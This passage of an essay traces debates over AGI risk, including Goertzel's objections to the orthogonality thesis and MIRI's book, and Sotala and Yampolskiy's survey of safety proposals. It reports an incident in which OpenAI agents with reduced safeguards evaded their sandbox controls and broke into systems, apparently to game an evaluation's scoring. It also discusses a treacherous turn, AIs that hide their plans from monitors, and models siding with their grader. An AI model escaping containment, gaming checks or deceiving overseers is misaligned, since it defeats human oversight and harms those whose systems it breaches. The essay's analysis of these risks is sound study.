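The best reply to Wang came from a reader in the comments, who wrote that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with much more uncertainty about the result, "that sounds like a really bad thing to be trying to do." The reader thought Wang had a good argument against funding safety research that could not succeed, but none against the other half of Muehlhauser's proposal, to stop funding research that made AI more capable. Someone who expects an AGI's goals to change has to worry about every later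 experience, in addition to getting the goals right at the start.

Others defended Wang. One pointed out that children on average grow up to be average people, and very few become Genghis Khan. Another reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

The average is also the wrong measure when there are many copies. Suppose a good education leaves an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of acquiring a dangerous goal. Most parents would be happy with those odds. But a company that ran 10,000 copies, each with its own experiences, could expect about ten to acquire such a goal every year.

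Another defender argued that developers would have advantages that parents lack. They could monitor an AI's thoughts, raise it in a virtual world they controlled, and copy the AIs that turned out well. These are real advantages, but the control ends when the AI leaves the virtual world to do useful work. If Wang is right, its new experiences will then start changing its goals.

Studying an AI also becomes harder as it gets smarter. One commenter imagined monkeys who keep a man in a cave and make him produce better food and toys for them. They know he is trying to escape when he walks toward the entrance, but they see nothing wrong when he sits quietly at the back, building a machine gun from spare parts.

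Wang was right that researchers need working systems to learn how training affects behavior. But this only justifies building systems weak enough that their teachers can survive a mistake. It doesn't justify building more powerful ones before the theory of education exists, and his uncertainty supports Muehlhauser's position on that question.

### The orthogonality thesis

Wang thought intelligence was "morally neutral", meaning that designers could give an intelligent system any initial goals. This is close to what Nick Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could want to help people or only to calculate the digits of pi. The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other.

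Goertzel did not deny this, but he asked who cared what was possible "in principle". He instead proposed an *Interdependency Thesis*, which held that intelligence and goals strongly influence each other in practice, so some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate pi would probably lose that goal once connected to the real world and adopt a less idiotic one.

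A commenter replied that plenty of intelligent humans are fascinated by pi. They invent new ways to calculate it, build supercomputers to do so and prove theorems about it. This shows that intelligence does not make people bored with pi, but these people also care about other things, such as their families, and Goertzel was denying that a superintelligence could care only about pi.

Even if Goertzel was right about that, people could still be in danger. An AI with a rich and fascinating set of goals that did not include human welfare would be as dangerous as one whose only goal was to calculate pi. The Interdependency Thesis would be reassuring only if greater intelligence made concern for humans more likely, and Goertzel gave no evidence in 2012 that it would.

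Readers also disputed who had the burden of proof. One commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's exchange thought the institute had made a tactical mistake by naming the thesis, since a name suggested that its supporters had a separate claim to defend. The commenter placed the burden on people who think we can infer something about an agent's goals from its great power to achieve them. That is a reasonable starting point, but it supports only ignorance about an AI's goals, not the conclusion that they will be bad.

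Muehlhauser and Goertzel also argued about Bostrom's claim that certain means, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. Goertzel objected, as he had to Omohundro's paper, that this assumed something like natural selection. Muehlhauser answered that planning was enough, because an agent that works out how to achieve its goals will find these means. Muehlhauser had the stronger argument, but Goertzel's criticism of the vague wording was fair. In 2015 he asked whether "wide range" meant 90%, 10% or 0.01%.

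### Four and a half points out of six

By 2015, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the institute's ideas to a much larger audience. In a long review of the book and Yudkowsky's collected blog posts, Goertzel reduced their shared view to six claims and said how far he agreed with each.

| Claim | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| Known physics very likely allows superintelligence | Agreed |
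| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely way to get there | Agreed |
| People will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine will do | Agreed |
| A human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, if free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing them | Agreed |
| It will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values | Partly agreed |
| This would quite likely end the human race | Mostly disagreed |

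The fourth row is a large concession. If an AGI will probably abandon its human-friendly goals, people cannot rely on a good upbringing to protect them in the long run. Goertzel's optimism then has to rest on the last two rows, and his reasons there were thin. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might find some other place to play and leave humans alone, but wrote that people could no more predict this than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason for optimism.

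He used the same kind of argument against the idea that AIs will protect their goals. He thought that if powerful AGIs competed, the winners would be those free to create successors completely unlike themselves. An AGI that kept its utility function would have fewer designs to choose from and would probably lose. This may well be true, but the competition would eliminate kindness to humans as readily as an obsession with pi.

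Goertzel also repeated that real AGIs would grow from systems that people had built, taught and worked with, rather than being random minds, and that the human world would continue to shape them as they changed. But this is a weak reason for confidence about an AGI that has rewritten itself many times, since by his own account it will probably have moved away from its starting goals.

Bostrom had warned of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested studying it in AIs below human level. Researchers could vary how the AIs were built and how their makers treated them, and see which ones turned against their makers. The suggestion is sensible, but good results would be hard to interpret. A weak AI might behave well because it is trustworthy, because it is not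 clever enough to plan a betrayal, or because it can tell that it is still too weak to win.

Goertzel thought many of Bostrom's other examples, such as an AI that makes people smile by paralyzing their faces, were problems only for machines designed to maximize a reward. He preferred a theory of "open-ended intelligence" by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as many different agents gradually learning to coordinate, with no goal fixed in advance. Evolution, one of their main examples, is not encouraging, because it has no goal and has still wiped out most of the species that ever lived. Developers instead trained their models with rewards, so the problems Goertzel set aside apply to the systems people use.

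Goertzel's complaint about power was stronger. Bostrom had described an international project that might physically isolate its scientists, and had noted that all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed only one person. Goertzel quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few people in charge. Anyone who wants to restrict AGI to a small group needs to answer that question, even if AGI is as dangerous as Bostrom feared.

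### The book and its condition

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title leaves out a condition in the book's central claim, which is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow today's AI by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network until its behavior scores well. They say that developers do not design the network's goals, and that nobody knows how to make sure those goals are the ones developers intended.

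The two also helped write a shorter statement of MIRI's case. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, divided it into five points:

1. AI progress will not stop at human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. The goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Governments can prevent the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough.

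They used the board game Go to support the first point. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI, but the rules of Go supply the goal, so a program does not have to choose one. The third point, which Goertzel attacked, therefore needs separate support.

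In his reply to the book, Goertzel called future AGIs our "mind children". He argued that they will come from a very small and biased part of the space of possible minds, because their makers will start them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He also offered the evidence for interdependence that had been missing in 2012. He argued that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to have more warmth and compassion, and that humans, the most intelligent mammals, extend their compassion furthest.

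This is weak evidence about machines. Evolution favored warm feelings in mammals because they feed and protect their young, but computer programs did not evolve under that pressure. Humans are also an awkward example, since they care about more kinds of animals than any other species does but have driven many of those kinds to extinction.

Goertzel also cited language models as evidence. Developers can influence their behavior through training, which he said "hints that value learning is tractable". He thought this counted against the orthogonality thesis, but it is better evidence for it. If developers can train equally capable models to behave in quite different ways, then capability does not determine values. The models do show that training can produce good behavior across a wide range of ordinary situations. That is encouraging, and anyone who expected AI to misunderstand simple human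 wishes should take it seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares worried about whether the good behavior would last once a system no longer needed human approval.

A reader pointed out in the comments that Goertzel had also misdescribed the book by accusing it of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, when its claim was about current techniques. Goertzel doubted those techniques too. He wrote that larger language models were "of course" not going to produce AGI, and that he was building Hyperon differently partly to make it more capable of deliberately doing good. So he and Yudkowsky agreed that the leading companies were using a poor method for making AGI safe, but Goertzel thought he had a better one.

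The second of these beliefs has become hard to defend. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived, and so did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that neither had defined the term. The society reported Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an AI must work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Whether or not Astra counts as AGI, if developers can get this far with neural networks, the book's condition covers the systems most likely to become superintelligent, and Hyperon's design will not protect anyone from them.

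### What the July 2026 break-in showed

In 2010, Goertzel worried mainly about what "nasty people" would do with early AGIs. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not fit that worry, because nobody told the agents to carry it out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards during the evaluation. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and acted in ways "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

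Some experts thought the word "rogue" was wrong. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought it had simply cheated. He spoke in July, before METR reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. But Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard about such cheating in 2003. A machine can pursue a high score by means its makers would have forbidden without hating anyone or rebelling.

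The agents were still far from the superintelligence in the book. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. The July agents were the first kind. The incident is good evidence that current training can leave capable systems with aims their developers did not intend, but only weak evidence about whether such systems would try to take over if they could.

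Outsiders also lack some of the facts. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described criticism of the investigations carried out by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The two organizations had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. They did not investigate the agents' earlier efforts to break out of the test environment and move through OpenAI's network, though doing so might have revealed more about how the behavior began.

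In October, METR reviewed a claim by another company, Anthropic, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

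This counts against Goertzel's argument from language models. If training had reliably given the models good values, METR could have relied on those values when it judged the risk. It does not prove Yudkowsky right, since failing to rule out misalignment is different from finding it. But the safety that comes from limited capability shrinks as models improve, and at the pace METR has measured, it may not last long.

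### Where they stood in late 2026

Yudkowsky remained pessimistic. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky's opening position was that aligning a superintelligence is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything much like them. This claim is milder than the book's title suggests, because it leaves open that better institutions might succeed. Irving signaled strong disagreement.

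Goertzel moved a little in the other direction. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) still called the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". But he found many of the new critics' points reasonable, including that the risks were real and that developers were not taking adequate care. He gave these critics more credit than earlier ones because they worked on real AI systems. He also thought their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

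A day later, Goertzel (2026) wrote about a researcher who had publicly quit Anthropic over the risk of extinction. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he argued that the resignation was part of an organized media campaign, though he accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt. Even if he was right about the campaign, that would tell us little about the danger, because people can publicize a true warning as skillfully as a false one.

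Goertzel's remedy was still to spread AGI among many people. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he answered Anthropic's argument that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, so a rare fault could compound from one model to the next. For example, if each new generation had a 2% chance of picking up a serious, unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one such fault over 20 generations would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Anthropic wanted to preserve the option of slowing down or pausing. Goertzel called its reasoning shallow and preferred decentralized networks. He promised a method that would make these networks hard for adversaries to *fork*, or copy and develop separately.

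Such a method would help with the main weakness of his open-source plan with Pitt. But if a fault spread through a network that no single party controls, thousands of owners would have to agree to the pause that Anthropic wanted to keep available.

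## Who took up these proposals

By 2026 Goertzel had been proposing ways to make AGI safe for more than twenty years. If he and the other builders linked machine ethics with Friendly AI, people in those fields should have used some of their proposals. Citations and reprints are useful but limited evidence of whether they did. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but not that it changed the author's design or argument. A missing citation shows even less. For example, Muehlhauser debated Goertzel at length in 2012 but did not mention him in a chapter on machine ethics published that year.

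### Machine ethicists and AGI research

The Andersons printed Hall's chapter, *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines*, in the "Visions for Machine Ethics" part of their anthology. Two papers from the other field clearly used it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) listed the chapter in a footnote among discussions of self-improving AI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) took Hall's list of invariants from it and argued that these traits would not keep people safe. Muehlhauser, Helm and Sotala all wrote for the institute. Both pairs also cited *Beyond AI*, so they might well have known Hall's ideas without the anthology.

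The best example of machine ethicists using an AGI design involves a different builder, Stan Franklin, who edited the proceedings of the 2008 AGI conference with Wang and Goertzel. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, by Wallach, Franklin and Allen, describes how LIDA, Franklin's computer model of the human mind, might make moral decisions.

LIDA runs a cycle five to ten times a second, choosing an action in each, and spreads a hard decision over many cycles. Suppose an agent is tempted to copy Photoshop without paying for it. The idea wins the competition for the agent's attention, and a timer starts. If no objection comes up before time runs out, the agent copies the program. But the agent's memory links copying with stealing, which brings up the rule against theft. A small piece of code that looks for objections then stops the timer. Another piece of code may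 supply a reason in favor and restart the timer. Each restart allows less time, so the agent eventually has to decide. If it applies the rule often enough, the rule becomes a habit and the agent stops considering copying the program.

This design was mostly theoretical. Wallach and colleagues said that their ideas for meeting harder challenges, such as delicate social negotiations, would at first be "only theories with no proof of concept". They also called LIDA morally neutral, because an agent built on it might follow a strong impulse without considering anyone else.

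In the same paper, they described AGI and machine morality as distinct fields whose overlap had been "minimal". The overlap they saw mostly concerned Friendly AI, for which they cited Yudkowsky. They cited Goertzel for a forecast he gave them privately in 2009, that scientists with enough funding could complete an AGI within ten years.

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay for the National Humanities Center, Allen wrote that he was skeptical about the singularity and that friendly AI would need "considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts". In the discussion under the essay, he said that AI enthusiasts, "for all their huffing and puffing", were overly optimistic about what AGI would take. He also criticized the Andersons' program there, questioning its idea of moral expertise and its thin description of each dilemma. But he treated the program as an interesting method with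 faults, whereas he treated AGI mostly as a prediction he doubted.

People from both fields also wrote for the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*. One of its editors was James Moor, who drew the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents that machine ethicists relied on. According to *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a contents list for the book, Allen replied to Yudkowsky's chapter, and Allen and Wallach replied to Omohundro's. Goertzel and Loosemore wrote a chapter on why an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, is probable, but Peter Bishop, not Allen or Wallach, replied to it. The machine ethicists were therefore responding to Yudkowsky directly rather than through a builder of general AI.

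### What institute authors cited

Institute authors also made their case directly to machine ethicists. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) argued that several of the field's usual assumptions would fail for a machine much smarter than people. The table shows how many works by three of the builders this paper and two later ones cited, counting only works with one of the three as first author.

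| | Hall | Hibbard | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues, 2009 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Shulman and colleagues cited *Beyond AI* only as one of five works suggesting that superintelligence might arrive within decades. This is a little surprising, because they attacked an assumption central to Hall's book. They wrote that machine ethicists took it for granted that people would stay more powerful than machines, so that machines could have a game-theoretic reason to cooperate. But an advanced AI, they argued, might be able to impose its preferences by force, so it would have to want what people want for its own sake. Hall had admitted the same weakness under "The Bad News", but they did not discuss his attempt to deal with it. They cited him for his view of when AGI might come, much as Wallach, Franklin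 and Allen cited Goertzel.

Shulman and colleagues also recommended building machines that rank outcomes with an explicit utility function, because machines that follow fixed rules handle new situations poorly. Hall had described a similar design in his 2006 lecture and recommended it in the 2011 anthology. But they credited their version to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, so the similarity is not evidence that they borrowed from Hall.

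Muehlhauser and Helm treated Hall partly as an opponent. They quoted his point that criminals tend to have low IQs and answered that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain the pattern. They cited Hibbard once, using the 2012 journal version of his paper on model-based utility functions to support their description of an advanced AI's goals as a utility function that assigns value to states of the world.

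Muehlhauser and Helm addressed most of their chapter to machine ethicists. They asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce any moral theory exactly as stated. The genie would minimize suffering by painlessly killing everyone, and it would satisfy people's desires by rewiring their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended extrapolating people's values instead, with CEV as their example. They listed the Andersons' prima facie duties among the theories they had no room to test. But they used the story of the tank-spotting network to warn that a machine taught by cases can learn the wrong rule, and this warning also applies to MedEthEx.

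A reading list is even weaker evidence. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists a paper that Hall gave at the 2008 AGI conference, directly below one called "Robot ethics: Why 'Friendly AI' won't work".

### How Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals

The builders got much more attention in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which cites more than 300 works. Sotala worked at MIRI and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville, and they thanked both Goertzel and Hibbard for comments. The survey cites eight works by Yudkowsky and more by Goertzel, partly because it was meant to map the field. Its citation counts are therefore a better measure of how much each person had proposed than of how much others had relied on those proposals.

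Sotala and Yampolskiy also noted that two separate communities worked on moral decisions by machines. One was machine ethics, for which they cited the Andersons and Wallach, among others. They called the other "AGI ethics" and gave two examples, Goertzel's GOLEM and a chapter by Yudkowsky. So they placed Goertzel in the same community as Yudkowsky, despite the quarrels between the two men, rather than between the two communities.

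Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals into actions by society, external limits on an AGI, and features of the AGI's own design. To sort the designs, they borrowed a distinction directly from the machine ethicists Wallach and Allen. A top-down design implements an ethical theory, while a bottom-up design lets moral behavior develop through something like evolution or learning. This is a clear case of an idea from machine ethics affecting work on Friendly AI, though it affected only how a survey was organized.

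| Proposal | Where they put it | Their opinion of that group |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's call for regulation | Society | Worth supporting, though hard to do well |
| Hall's rules of property and trade | Society | Needs safe AGIs to enforce the rules |
| Hibbard's plan to test AI designs in simulations | External limits | Useful as a first line of defense |
| AGIs that police each other (Hall; Goertzel and Pitt) | External limits | Fails unless most of them are safe |
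| Hibbard's 2012 design; Goertzel's aggregated and blended volition | Design: value learning | Most reliable in the long run, if it can work |
| Goertzel and Bugaj's stages; Goertzel and Pitt's six types of memory | Design: human-like AGI | Less reliable, but possibly easier to build |
| Hall's invariants; Hibbard's 2001 plan | Design: bottom-up | Unworkable |
| GOLEM | Design: formal verification | Very important, but may prove impossible |
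| AI Nanny | Design: a group of its own | Has promise, but may not work |

Value learning means having the AI find out what people want instead of giving it a list of values. Sotala and Yampolskiy favored it because they thought human values were too complicated for any list. Goertzel's attempts at a list illustrate the difficulty. In 2004 he considered telling an AGI to maximize happiness, saw problems with this, and added growth and then choice. Both were also on his 2015 list for OpenCog. Each addition fixed a fault in the previous version, but nothing showed that three values were enough.

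The same group includes the Andersons' programs, which Sotala and Yampolskiy described as simpler value learners. They objected that such a program could hardly learn a moral rule that did not fit the duties its makers had already chosen.

They had doubts about the other value learners too. An AI using CEV might have to model how everyone on Earth would change, and it would need to behave safely before it had finished doing so. They thought Goertzel and Pitt's blended volition would need less computing, because people would do much of the work by talking. But they thought it would fail in a hard takeoff, and that if it required everyone to agree, anyone who stood to lose could block it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing a plan, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of agreeing (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a group of 1,000 has about a 0.004% chance.

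### Why they rejected Hall's invariants

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that evolution favors tit-for-tat less than a strategy of appearing cooperative when that helps and cheating when one can get away with it. Tit-for-tat also assumes that both sides are equally powerful. They cited research finding that people who feel powerful tend to value weaker people less, ignore social norms and feel less compassion for others' suffering. That research is about humans, so it is no better a guide to machines than Hall's figures on crime and IQ. But the argument about incentives does not depend on that research. It also applies to Hall's idea of machines that publish their goals, because an AGI has a reason to stay open to inspection only while it needs others more than they need it.

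They argued against relying on trade, using the example of Britain's working horses. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Joe, in Hall's story about widgets and doohickeys, could end up in the same position.

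They rejected Hibbard's 2001 plan because a machine trained by reward is safe only while people can stop it from getting the reward in unwanted ways. They added that an AI can behave well in tests for reasons quite unlike a human's and then behave unexpectedly elsewhere. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader behaved as this warning would lead one to expect.

### Proofs and human-like minds

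Sotala and Yampolskiy judged GOLEM more favorably, perhaps too favorably. They discussed it under formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do, but Goertzel had offered only an informal argument that GOLEM would keep its goals. They also warned that a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Cryptographers had proved some communications protocols secure, but attackers later broke software that used them because the proofs did not accurately describe how the protocols worked in practice. A proof about human values would be much harder to get right. Still, they saw no other way to be highly confident that an AGI was safe, and thought people should at least try formal verification.

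Their second choice for the long run, after value learning, was an AGI with a mind like a human's, which might pick up human values as people do. They put LIDA and Goertzel's work on moral development in this category. They worried that a small difference from a human mind might produce values most people would hate, and that humans themselves often abuse power. They also worried that LIDA behaves well only if moral considerations win the competition for attention each time, which would be hard to guarantee after the system had changed drastically. Yudkowsky had been asking since 2001 whether an AI's values would survive its changes to itself, and they now raised the same question as an objection to LIDA, which machine ethicists had helped to develop.
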